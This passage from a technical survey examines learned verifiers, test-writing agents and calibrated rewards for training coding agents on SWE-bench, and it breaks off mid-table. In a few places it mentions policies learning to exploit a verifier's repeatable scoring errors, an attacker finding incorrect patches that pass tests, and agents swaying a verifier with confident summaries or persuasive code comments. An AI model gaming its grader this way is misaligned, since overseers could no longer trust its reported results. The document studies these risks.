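If weak generated tests are the bottleneck, developers can train the test writer instead of relying on a model's opinion of the patch. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with two separately trained copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. A Test agent reads the issue and the broken code and writes a test. A Repair agent writes a patch but cannot edit the test or read its source. If the patch fails, the Repair agent sees the test's output and may revise the patch up to five times. The Test agent never sees the patch, so mistakes in the patch cannot influence the test, but both agents may still misread the issue in the same way.

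In one Django task, for example, the first patch checked an argument's type only when the argument was non-empty, so an empty list raised no error. The independently written test required an error, and its failure led the Repair agent to correct the condition.

The Test agent first imitated 5,000 trajectories from a DeepSeek model and then trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on what happens when the test runs on the broken code, on the human fix, and on up to eight other patches that the official tests have already labelled correct or incorrect. For these patches, the measure is balanced accuracy:

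balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches that pass + share of incorrect patches that fail)

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent submits no valid test | −0.2 |
| The test does not fail on the broken code, or does not pass on the human fix | 0 |
| It meets both conditions, with balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| It meets both conditions, with balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
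| It meets both conditions, with balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

A test that accepts all four correct patches and rejects three of four incorrect ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.875 and earns a reward of 0.5. A test earns half as much if the agent took much longer to write it than the quickest attempt took. The reward only partly discourages toxic tests, because a test fitted so closely to the human fix that it rejects all other correct patches still earns 0.2.

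Before training, 22.2% of the model's tests failed on the broken code and passed on the human fix. Imitation raised this to 39.6% and reinforcement learning to 62.2%, compared with 87.8% for the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Training used only Python. The skill carried over to Rust (66.7%) and C++ (58.3%), but much less to C (26.1%) and hardly at all to Java (2.4%).

The effect on repair depended on the quality of the tests. These are the shares of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

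| Source of test feedback | Original Repair agent | Trained Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original Test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official fail-to-pass tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Feedback from the untrained model's tests was worse than no feedback, because it led the Repair agent to change patches to satisfy wrong requirements. Of the trained pair's 11.4-point gain over the starting model, 7.1 points come from better first patches and 4.3 from the tests. The pair uses more compute than a single attempt, so using that compute in other ways might produce some of the same gain.

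A single test may also cover too little of a larger task. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's own tests raised its score by only 0.7 points, while the official tests raised it by 11.8.

These experiments use tests to guide revision, while Jain and colleagues use them to choose among finished patches, so the two sets of results do not show whether a better test writer would make a learned verifier unnecessary. A person can run a failing test and check whether what it requires is reasonable, but cannot check a score of 0.3 in this way. However, several patches can pass all the tests, and the learned verifier in R2E-Gym helped mainly by breaking such ties.

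### Does the verifier inherit the tests' errors?

A learned verifier is trained on patches labelled by tests, so if the tests accept wrong patches, its training data contains wrong patches labelled YES. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which, for at least 25% of R2E-Gym's tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests. The attacker was looking for such patches, so trajectories from ordinary agents are probably mislabelled less often, but gaps in the tests are common. A verifier trained on these labels might learn the tests' errors and add its own.

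For scattered errors, this conclusion is too pessimistic. Suppose the tests make mistakes at fixed rates that do not depend on anything in the trajectory. If p is the true chance that a patch is correct, an ideal verifier trained on the noisy labels gives a score of

false-positive rate + J × p

where J is, as before, 1 minus the two error rates. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, a hopeless patch scores 0.10 and a certainly correct one 0.80. The scores are compressed, but the ranking is exactly right. The verifier can even be more accurate than its labels. It learns from thousands of trajectories what failed fixes look like, so it can give a low score to a bad patch that happened to meet a weak set of tests.

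Blind spots that the tests share, however, carry over to the verifier. If tests across the training projects seldom try an empty list, patches that mishandle empty lists are nearly always labeled YES, and the verifier learns to accept them. More data of the same kind reinforces the error. The objection therefore holds to the extent that test writers tend to overlook the same things, which seems likely for security flaws and unusual inputs.

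Some experiments show that training can tolerate a noisy grader, but they mostly involve scattered errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems while deliberately corrupting the reward. Inverting all the test results for a group of attempts 20% of the time reduced performance by less than one point on average, although the confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. They redrew the noise each time a problem came up and note that it does not represent persistent blind spots.

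They also replaced the test runs with a model that read the code and predicted each test's result. In single training runs, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter predictor, close to the 0.900 from real tests, but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter predictor. A learned grader thus adds its own errors to any it inherits from the tests, and a weak grader can add many.

R2E-Gym's eight-point gain from combining verifiers shows that the learned verifier adds information that the generated tests lack. It does not rule out inherited errors, because the benchmark's official tests decided which choices were correct. A verifier that misses the same bugs as those tests loses no points for it. To measure inherited errors, researchers would have to train a verifier on labels from ordinary tests and evaluate it with much stronger tests or careful human review, which none of the studies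 above did.

The closest evidence comes from *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), which tested verifiers on records of real work with coding agents. It used outcomes such as whether developers merged the code and how much of it survived. Verifiers trained only on benchmark trajectories had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48, no better than guessing, which is a strong reason for caution about relying on them outside benchmarks. The result doesn't show how much of the poor performance comes from errors in the tests, because real requests also differ from benchmark issues and a merge depends on much more than correctness.

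Another defence is that a verifier may learn more than its labels contain. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) suggested that a critic trained on test results might learn to tell better programs from worse ones among those that pass, but called this ability hypothetical. A YES/NO training objective does not reward that ability. A verifier might score clean code higher because clean code passes more often, but the objective does not train it to lower the score of a clumsy patch that it predicts with high confidence will pass.

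Developers can also change where the labels come from. The real-world critic adds merge and survival data to its training. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) skips this training and has a general-purpose model compare candidates in pairs. This avoids labels from one set of tests, but the model may have learned similar biases in its earlier training.

Better labels may be the most practical answer. Pan and colleagues needed 2,636 labelled trajectories and Jain and colleagues 5,700, whereas Reflection's reinforcement learning involved more than 100 million attempts. Extra tests, repeated audits or expert review would be impractical for every attempt in a run that large, but they are feasible for a few thousand training examples. A verifier trained on those examples could then apply the stricter standard to new patches, as far as it can recognise the same flaws without running the code.

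## Accuracy and calibration when a learned verifier is used as a training reward

A learned verifier's score can also serve as a reward during policy training. Most earlier work measured verifiers by their results in best-of-K selection. *SWE-RM*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a case in which that measure would have been badly misleading for choosing a verifier to use in training.

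Two early verifiers, A and B, were almost equally good at selection. When each served as the reward for reinforcement learning, the policy improved steadily with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from best-of-K selection | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.077 | 0.210 |
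| Successes to failures in the training data | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Agents that produced the training data | Qwen and Claude models | Claude only |
| Sources of training tasks | several | one |

Both verifiers were trained on 20,000 trajectories. The team concludes that a verifier used as a training reward also needs good AUC and calibration, which cannot be inferred from selection results.

### Why good selection is not enough

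Selection depends only on which candidate ranks first, but reinforcement learning uses every score. Each score affects the advantage of its own attempt and, through the group average, the advantages of all the others. In the invented example below, two verifiers score the same eight attempts, and the advantage is the score minus the group average of 0.5.

| Attempt | Correct? | Score from X | Advantage | Score from Y | Advantage |
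|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | yes | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | yes | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 5 | no | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 6 | no | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 7 | no | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 8 | no | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

Both verifiers select attempt 1, so they perform equally in best-of-8 selection. As a reward, Y discourages three of the four correct attempts and reinforces three of the four incorrect ones. The real verifier B had a less severe overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect attempts. On eight randomly chosen tasks with 32 attempts each, A consistently gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures, whereas B often did the reverse.

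Research on reward models for general chat and instruction-following supports the distinction. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. Selection would be unaffected because it depends only on the order of the scores. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. Many training methods, including the one in *SWE-RM*, divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. This stretches compressed scores and should ease the problem, but it also magnifies meaningless differences.

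*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found a similar difference between selection and reinforcement learning. Its scores strongly predicted how well a reward model would do at selection, but results in reinforcement learning also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

### Expected calibration error

The AUC measures ranking and ignores the size of the scores. Calibration is about their size: of all the attempts that get a score near 0.7, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the attempts into bins by score, ten equally wide bins in this case, and compare each bin's average score with the share of its attempts that are correct:

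ECE = sum over bins of (attempts in bin / all attempts) × |share correct − average score|

For example, suppose ten attempts fall into three bins:

| Average score in bin | Attempts | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.13. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the verifier is overconfident.

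A low ECE does not make a verifier useful. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, note that a predictor that always outputs the average success rate has an ECE of zero. In the example, a verifier that gave all ten attempts a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish the five correct attempts from the others. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore report the ECE but base their comparisons on measures that also reward informative scores.

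The simplest form of reinforcement learning takes the change to the model that would make an attempt more likely and multiplies it by the attempt's reward. *SWE-RM* argues in an appendix that a perfectly calibrated verifier produces, on average, the same update as the true correctness labels, but this holds only if the score captures everything about correctness that bears on the direction of the update. The constant verifier is a counterexample, because it is perfectly calibrated but its average update is zero, so the model learns nothing.

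Poor calibration can also be harmless. If a verifier's scores are all half of what they should be, its ECE is high, but subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as the correct scores would. Errors harm training when they change the order or relative spacing of the scores for attempts at the same task, which ECE does not measure directly.

The ECE also depends on which attempts are scored, and these change as the policy trains. The team measured A and B on trajectories from a fixed model, Qwen3-Coder-Max, so the figures in the first table do not show how well calibrated B was when training collapsed. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during training, though for a small model solving maths problems and with a reward model built by their own company. The reward model's ECE was 0.074 over 25,600 of the policy's answers, compared with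 0.141 for an ordinary judge based on the same underlying model. In a separate run on problems that the policy mostly failed, the reward model became overconfident, with an average score of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct.

### What the verifier needs to learn from

The team then looked for training data that would make a verifier do well on all three measures. It started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses only 3 billion for each token. The verifier reads a trajectory and its patch and answers YES or NO, and its score is computed as in Pan and colleagues' verifier. The team collected over 400,000 trajectories from two Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4, labelled them with fail-to-pass tests, and kept about 100,000. It discarded incomplete trajectories and tasks that no agent had solved, since the tests for such tasks are often unfair. For evaluation,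 each agent attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 32 times.

The amount of data had a large effect on calibration:

| Training trajectories | ECE |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.481 |
| 2,000 | 0.158 |
| 5,000 | 0.232 |
| 25,000 | 0.137 |
| 100,000 | 0.067 |

Selection improved as the training set grew to 25,000 trajectories and only slightly after that, while the ECE halved again. Verifiers trained on fewer than about 5,000 trajectories could select worse when given more candidates, probably because a larger pool is more likely to include an unfamiliar kind of failure, which the verifier may wrongly score highest and select. If experts labeled a few thousand trajectories to a stricter standard, those labels would probably be too few to train a verifier on their own and would have to be used to refine one already trained on many more test results.

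For the next comparison, the team kept the total amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of successes to failures. The columns for solved tasks show the result of choosing among 32 attempts.

| Successes : failures | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Solved, Flash | Solved, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
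| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

Flash and Max are two sizes of Qwen3-Coder. The team chose 2:1, the highest ratio its supply of successes allowed. ECE varied more than fourfold across the ratios, but selection results varied by only about two points, and Max's were best at 1:4.

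Much of the effect on calibration may reflect a mismatch in success rates, as with Pan and colleagues' verifier. At a 1:8 ratio, only 11% of the training trajectories are successes, while Max solves 67% of the benchmark's tasks. A verifier that always predicted the training average would therefore have an ECE of 0.56, close to the measured 0.541. If this mismatch is the main cause, 2:1 is a good ratio for agents that succeed about two times in three but may be a poor one for weaker agents.

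For Flash, training on a mixture of Qwen and Claude trajectories gave an AUC of 0.804, compared with 0.785 and 0.778 when each was used alone, and the lowest ECE. For Max, training on its own trajectories gave better calibration and slightly better selection. Among the task sources, SWE-rebench alone gave the best AUC, and the team added two others mainly to improve calibration.

Context length, the amount of text that the verifier can read at once, mattered more for selection:

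| Context length (tokens) | Trajectories short enough to score | Tasks solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

Most earlier verifiers could read at most 32,000 tokens, which is too few for seven in eight of these trajectories. With a limit of 16,000, the verifier can score almost none of them, and the result is about the same as for a single attempt. The last increase in the limit adds 1.4 points but makes only 0.5% more trajectories readable, so some of that gain may be noise.

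### Results in selection

Using the final verifier to pick among 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score from 51.6% for a single attempt to 62.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%. The table compares this verifier with Pan and colleagues' verifier and with two from DeepSWE, an open coding agent whose developers improved on R2E-Gym's verifiers.

| Verifier | Flash: AUC | Flash: ECE | Flash: solved | Max: AUC | Max: ECE | Max: solved |
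|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE, learned | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| DeepSWE, generated tests | – | – | 54.6% | – | – | 67.6% |
| *SWE-RM* | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

It also did best on OpenHands-LM-32B, an agent that produced none of its training data, with 48.8% against 44.6% for the next-best verifier. These gains are too large to be noise, but the team chose its training recipe using results on the same 500 tasks, which probably inflates the final figures slightly. *Dockerless* (2026), a later study, compares four other trained open-source verifiers but not this one.

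In the table, Pan and colleagues' verifier has almost the same AUC on Flash as the new one, 0.776 against 0.783, yet it is no better at selection than choosing at random. Its short context probably explains part of this. The way the team computes AUC may explain another part. They pool all 16,000 attempts, so at most about one pair in 500 compares two attempts at the same task, and a verifier can get a high AUC mainly by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks.

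That ability is useless for selection and for training methods that compare attempts only within a group. The relevant measure for both is the AUC within each task, which the team does not report. A's advantage over B in the pooled AUC may therefore overstate or understate the difference that mattered for training.

### Adding the score to the test reward

For reinforcement learning, the team adds the verifier's score to a fixed amount that depends on the outcome:

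| Outcome | Reward | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | 1 + score | 1 to 2 |
| The agent finishes, but the tests fail | score | 0 to 1 |
| The agent does not finish | score − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

Because the verifier's score lies between 0 and 1, no failing attempt can get a higher reward than a passing one, however wrong the verifier is. The reward ranges for unfinished attempts and finished failures overlap, so an unfinished attempt with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.4, which is higher than the reward for a finished failure with a score of 0.3.

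Suppose two of four attempts pass, with verifier scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and two finish but fail, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Adding 1 for each pass gives rewards of 1.9, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2, with an average of 1.05. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.85, +0.45, −0.45 and −0.85. Tests alone would give +0.5 to both passes and −0.5 to both failures. The verifier therefore distinguishes between attempts with the same test result, even in groups where every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

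This can reduce the effect of errors in the tests. If the second attempt passed only because the tests were weak, its low score reduces the reinforcement it gets. If the third was correct but the tests rejected it, training still discourages it, but less than the other failed attempt.

The role of calibration is clearer here than when the verifier is the only reward, because the size of the verifier's score matters relative to the fixed reward of 1 for passing. If the scores all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the verifier has little influence in groups with mixed results. If it often gives confident wrong scores, near 1 for failures and near 0 for some passing attempts, it can almost cancel the difference between passing and failing.

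### Results in reinforcement learning

The team fine-tuned another copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B on agent trajectories and used it as the policy. It attempted each training task 16 times, with up to 100 steps per attempt. The team trained it with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a relative of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a whole attempt, instead of limiting each token separately as GRPO does. The team ran about 100 training steps with each of four rewards: the hybrid, the tests alone, the final verifier alone, and a poorly calibrated verifier alone.

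On SWE-bench Verified, the hybrid reached 54.8% and the tests alone 51.8%. The verifier alone gave faster progress at first, thanks to its graded scores, but it fell behind later. The team attributes this to errors in the scores that no test corrected. On four other benchmarks, the results were as follows:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
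|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Verifier alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The hybrid beat the tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points on each of them. The good verifier alone roughly matched the tests, so developers could use it to train on tasks that have no usable tests.

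### How much a three-point gain supports

A three-point difference on 500 tasks is 15 tasks, and each trained policy attempted each task once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several agents ten times each on the same benchmark. Single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation could exceed 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting used in the *SWE-RM* evaluation, where the model always picks the most likely next token. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so chance could easily produce a three-point gap.

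The hybrid also won on the four other benchmarks, so its advantage is less likely to be due to chance in the evaluation. It could still come from a lucky training run, because all five benchmarks test the same trained models. Repeating the training with different random seeds would address this, but the team reports only one result for each reward.

Other experiments make a gain of this size plausible. In Cao and He (2026), *ExecuCritic*, a critic trains alongside the policy, on the same attempts. Its scores enter the advantage in proportion to how well they agree with the test results in that group:

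advantage = test advantage + 0.5 × rank correlation × critic advantage

The critic's scores count fully when it ranks the group's attempts as the tests do and are ignored when the two rankings are unrelated. Compared with training on tests alone, this method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 44.9% to 48.3% on average over six programming benchmarks and from 14.6% to 18.3% on SWE-bench Lite. On a DeepSeek model, the average gain was 3.3 points. Wu and colleagues took their second signal from the policy's assessment of its own behaviour and improved a 14-billion-parameter model from 32.1% to 34.7% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three evaluation runs. In a separate comparison, replacing that signal with a random one gave no improvement. These methods differ greatly from adding a verifier score, so they support the general idea of combining tests with a second signal more than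 they support that formula.

The evidence that calibration matters is weaker. The "poorly calibrated" verifier was trained on 5,000 trajectories, compared with about 100,000 for the better-calibrated one. Those 5,000 came from one agent and one source of tasks, and included more failures than successes. The verifier also had a lower AUC. Any of these differences could explain its poor results, and A and B differ in several ways too. Agnihotri and Kapoor come closer to a controlled comparison because their two judges share a base model and a calibration procedure. The judge with half the calibration error also ranked answers better, but they describe their hypothesis that it would train a better policy as only partly supported.

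Research on noisy rewards gives another reason to doubt that B's overall accuracy explains the collapse. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that random errors slow learning but don't reverse it as long as J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, stays above zero. When J is below zero, the policy gets steadily worse. Their experiments with a small model on Python tasks showed the same boundary. Plesner and colleagues also found that training tolerates considerable noise. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 5% each, the best test score during training was 0.892, and with 30% each it was still 0.869. At 50% each, where the reward contains no information about correctness, it was 0.781.

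B's AUC of 0.669 and its useful selections suggest that it was better than chance, at least at the start. If so, random errors should have slowed progress without causing a collapse. The collapse more likely came from errors in B's scores that the policy could learn to trigger repeatedly. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, one pattern of errors led to collapse while another with a strictly higher error rate only stopped progress early, so average error rates could not predict the outcome. B had learned only from Claude's trajectories, and a Qwen policy may have drifted towards kinds of failure that B had never seen and scored too highly. *SWE-RM* does not identify any such failure, so this explanation is a guess.

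A fairly simple experiment could distinguish poor calibration from the other explanations. Agnihotri and Kapoor correct their model's scores with a two-parameter formula that can be fitted on about a hundred labelled examples. Applying such a correction to B would lower the ECE but leave the order of the attempts, and therefore the AUC and the selection results, unchanged. If training still collapsed with the corrected scores, the cause would be B's ranking or errors that the policy had learned to exploit.

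## Verifiers that reason about patches or explore the repository

A verifier that reads one trajectory and answers YES or NO has limited evidence, and part of it is the agent's own account of its work. R4P and Dockerless ignore the trajectory. R4P compares several patches for the same issue and reasons in text before deciding which are correct, while Dockerless searches the repository before giving its verdict. The agent can't influence either verifier with a confident closing summary, but it could still do so with persuasive comments in its code.

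### Judging four patches at once

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, built R4P for issues that have no usable tests. In a survey of popular Python projects, they found that only 28% of otherwise suitable code contributions came with tests. R4P receives an issue and four patches, without the repository, the tests or the human fix. It writes out its reasoning and then lists the patches it judges correct. During training, the reward for an answer is

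reward = number of patches judged correctly / 4

and an answer in the wrong format gets 0. Suppose patches 2 and 3 are correct and the model lists 2, 3 and 4. Three of its four verdicts are right, so it earns 0.75.

R4P trains with GRPO. A verifier that judges one patch at a time can earn only 0 or 1, so its answers to a question often all get the same reward and give no training signal. For example, if a verifier is right about each patch 90% of the time, independently, and gives eight answers per question, all eight get the same reward 43% of the time with one patch per question, but only about 3% of the time with four. The disadvantage of judging several patches together is that the reward applies to the whole answer, so when an answer earns 0.75, training can reinforce its one wrong verdict along with the three right ones.

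A verifier can also get information about a patch from the other patches in its group. When two patches change the same line differently, the difference stands out, and patches that edit different places show more of the surrounding code. Before any training, judging patches in groups instead of one at a time raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 55.9% to 61.9%. Guessing would get about 50%.

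To train this model further, Xu and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet six times on each of 2,438 issues and labelled the 14,628 patches with tests. Only 30% passed, so the team dropped some of the failures to balance the data. After reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy reached 72.2% on 1,340 patches from four agents. On the same patches, OpenAI's o3 scored 71.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.7%. These differences are too small to rank the three models.

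Half of these patches were correct, so an accuracy of 72.2% means that J, the average gap in reward between correct and incorrect patches, is about 0.44. R4P's errors also tend to repeat. When the team sampled its verdict on each patch 32 times, the verdict never changed for 88.8% of patches. If the team used the evaluation patches for this test, R4P gave at least a sixth of them the same wrong verdict every time. The team regards this consistency as an advantage because it makes repeated voting unnecessary, but Egashira and colleagues' experiments suggest that repeatable errors are the most likely to damage training.

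The team also reports that reinforcement learning on single patches was unstable and barely beat ordinary fine-tuning. But later work suggests that training on individually labelled attempts can work with enough data and some preparation. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about one trajectory at a time. The model first imitated explanations by GPT-5.5, which had compared successful and failed attempts at the same issue. It then trained on roughly 100,000 more trajectories, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This second stage raised accuracy from 66% to 78%. The initial 66% was no better than always answering YES, since 66% of the test trajectories were successes. Even the final model accepted 36% of failed attempts.

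### An agent trained without running code

Xu and colleagues then used R4P as the only reward for an agent called Mini-SE. The agent has one tool that finds a function or class by name and another that replaces text in a file and rejects edits with syntax errors. It never runs the code. The team trained it from Qwen3-32B on 4,578 issues from R2E-Gym.

Mini-SE solved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, which the team describes as a 10.0% improvement over the untrained model. Using R4P to choose among 16 patches raised this to 32.8%. The success rate rose along with the training reward over 300 steps, so the policy does not seem to have learned to exploit R4P's mistakes in that time. The team did not train Mini-SE on test results for comparison, so the effect of the less accurate reward on the success rate is unknown.

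R4P scores a patch in less than a second, while running the tests takes 50 seconds on average. However, R4P scores only the patch, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not enough to train agents that write and run their own tests as they work.

### Searching the repository before the verdict

*Dockerless*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Douyin Group, takes its name from Docker, software for packaging a project with everything it needs to run. Building such a package for each training project is expensive and often fails. The verifier needs only the project's files, the issue, the candidate patch and the human fix. It reaches a verdict in four steps:

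1. The model reads the issue and the human fix, and writes two to four questions. They ask where the fix belongs, what the code should do, which tests would confirm it, or what else might break.
2. A sub-agent, which is another run of the same model, investigates each question. It searches the files with read-only commands and returns a short answer with file names and line numbers.
3. The model reads the issue, both patches and the answers, and outputs 1 if the candidate solves the issue and 0 if it does not.
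4. The probabilities of those two outputs become a score between 0 and 1, by the same formula as in Pan and colleagues' verifier.

In one example, a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib gave some text beside an axis the wrong colour. The human fix stored the right colour in a new variable, while the candidate patch chose it in a single inline condition. The sub-agents found evidence that the candidate covered both the horizontal and vertical axes and still distinguished inherited colours from explicit ones. The verifier gave the patch 0.996, and the patch also passed the tests. The learned verifier from DeepSWE gave it 0.035, and it scored 0.468 on a measure of textual similarity to the human fix.

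To train the verifier, the team had a stronger model, GLM-5, go through the same steps on patches with known test results. The team kept the examples whose final verdict agreed with the tests, covering 3,700 issues, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on them. This filter cannot guarantee sound reasoning, because a yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck.

The team compared verifiers on 776 patches, half of them correct. These are the AUCs:

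| Verifier | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash (several languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 0.610 | 0.537 |
| Jain and colleagues | 0.643 | 0.551 |
| DeepSWE, learned | 0.667 | 0.629 |
| Kimi-K2.5, no special training | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.4, no special training | 0.759 | 0.595 |
| *Dockerless* | 0.810 | 0.721 |

Searching the repository explains only a small part of this lead. Without any questions, the trained model still had an AUC of 0.783 on SWE-bench Verified, so the search added less than 0.03 of its 0.143 advantage over DeepSWE's verifier. Using six or eight questions instead of four gave slightly lower scores. Access to the human fix probably matters more. The general-purpose models were also given the fix, and on SWE-bench Verified they beat every earlier trained verifier in the comparison without searching the repository. The comparison did not include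 *SWE-RM*'s verifier, so it is unclear whether this approach beats a well-trained verifier that reads trajectories.

### Results as a filter and as a reward

The team next collected 16,000 trajectories from an agent working without the projects' usual dependencies, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the best 4,000, as selected by the verifier. It then trained the resulting model with 50 steps of reinforcement learning, using three different rewards. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

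| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Fine-tuning on all 16,000 | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on a random 4,000 | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 from full environments | 60.0 | 48.3 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the verifier's best 4,000 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| … then training with DeepSWE's verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
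| … then training with *Dockerless* | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| … then training with tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The evidence is stronger for filtering. The selected trajectories beat a random sample of the same size by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all three benchmarks, and did about as well as trajectories from full environments.

The agent trained with the verifier as its reward scored within 1.3 points of the agent trained on real tests on every benchmark. But reinforcement learning added little in any version. With this verifier it added 1.4 and 2.3 points on the first two benchmarks and nothing on SWE-bench Pro, and differences of that size are within the variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The agent trained on tests also worked in full environments, so the reward was not the only difference between the two agents. Training lasted fifty steps, which may be too few for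 a policy to learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

Scoring an attempt took about three minutes, which is far longer than R4P needs but only 7% of the total time, since the attempts themselves averaged 38 minutes.

### A bug that appears only when the code runs

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, describe a bug in the web framework Django that is easy to miss by reading. Django printed two-digit years incorrectly for dates before the year 1000, and one agent proposed this fix:

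`return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`

The file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date, and Python uses it instead of the built-in `format`. The built-in function would turn the year 476 into "0476", whose last two characters are the correct answer, "76". The file's version raises an error when it receives a plain number. The patch is valid Python and the file loads normally, so the error appears only when the program tries to print a year, and a test that does this exposes it immediately.

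R4P is given only the issue and the patches, so it would have no evidence that the other `format` function existed unless another patch in the group happened to include it. Dockerless could find the function with one search. But according to the prompts in *Dockerless*, neither the model that writes the questions nor the sub-agents are given the candidate patch, so they would find the conflict only if a question about the human fix happened to lead them to it. This part of the method resembles *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), in which an agent writes a rubric for grading patches.

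A model that can search the repository may still not look up the definitions a patch depends on. Ugare and Chandra gave Claude Opus 4.5 a repository and asked whether a patch would get the same test results as a working one. With an ordinary prompt, the model assumed that `format` was the built-in function and answered yes. They then had it fill in a template, which required it to state what each patch changed, trace each test through the code, and give either a counterexample or a reason why none existed. This time the model looked up `format` and found that it was not the built-in function.

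They also measured the effect on 200 patches, half of them correct. The models received the human-written fix and the test code, but could not run the project.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
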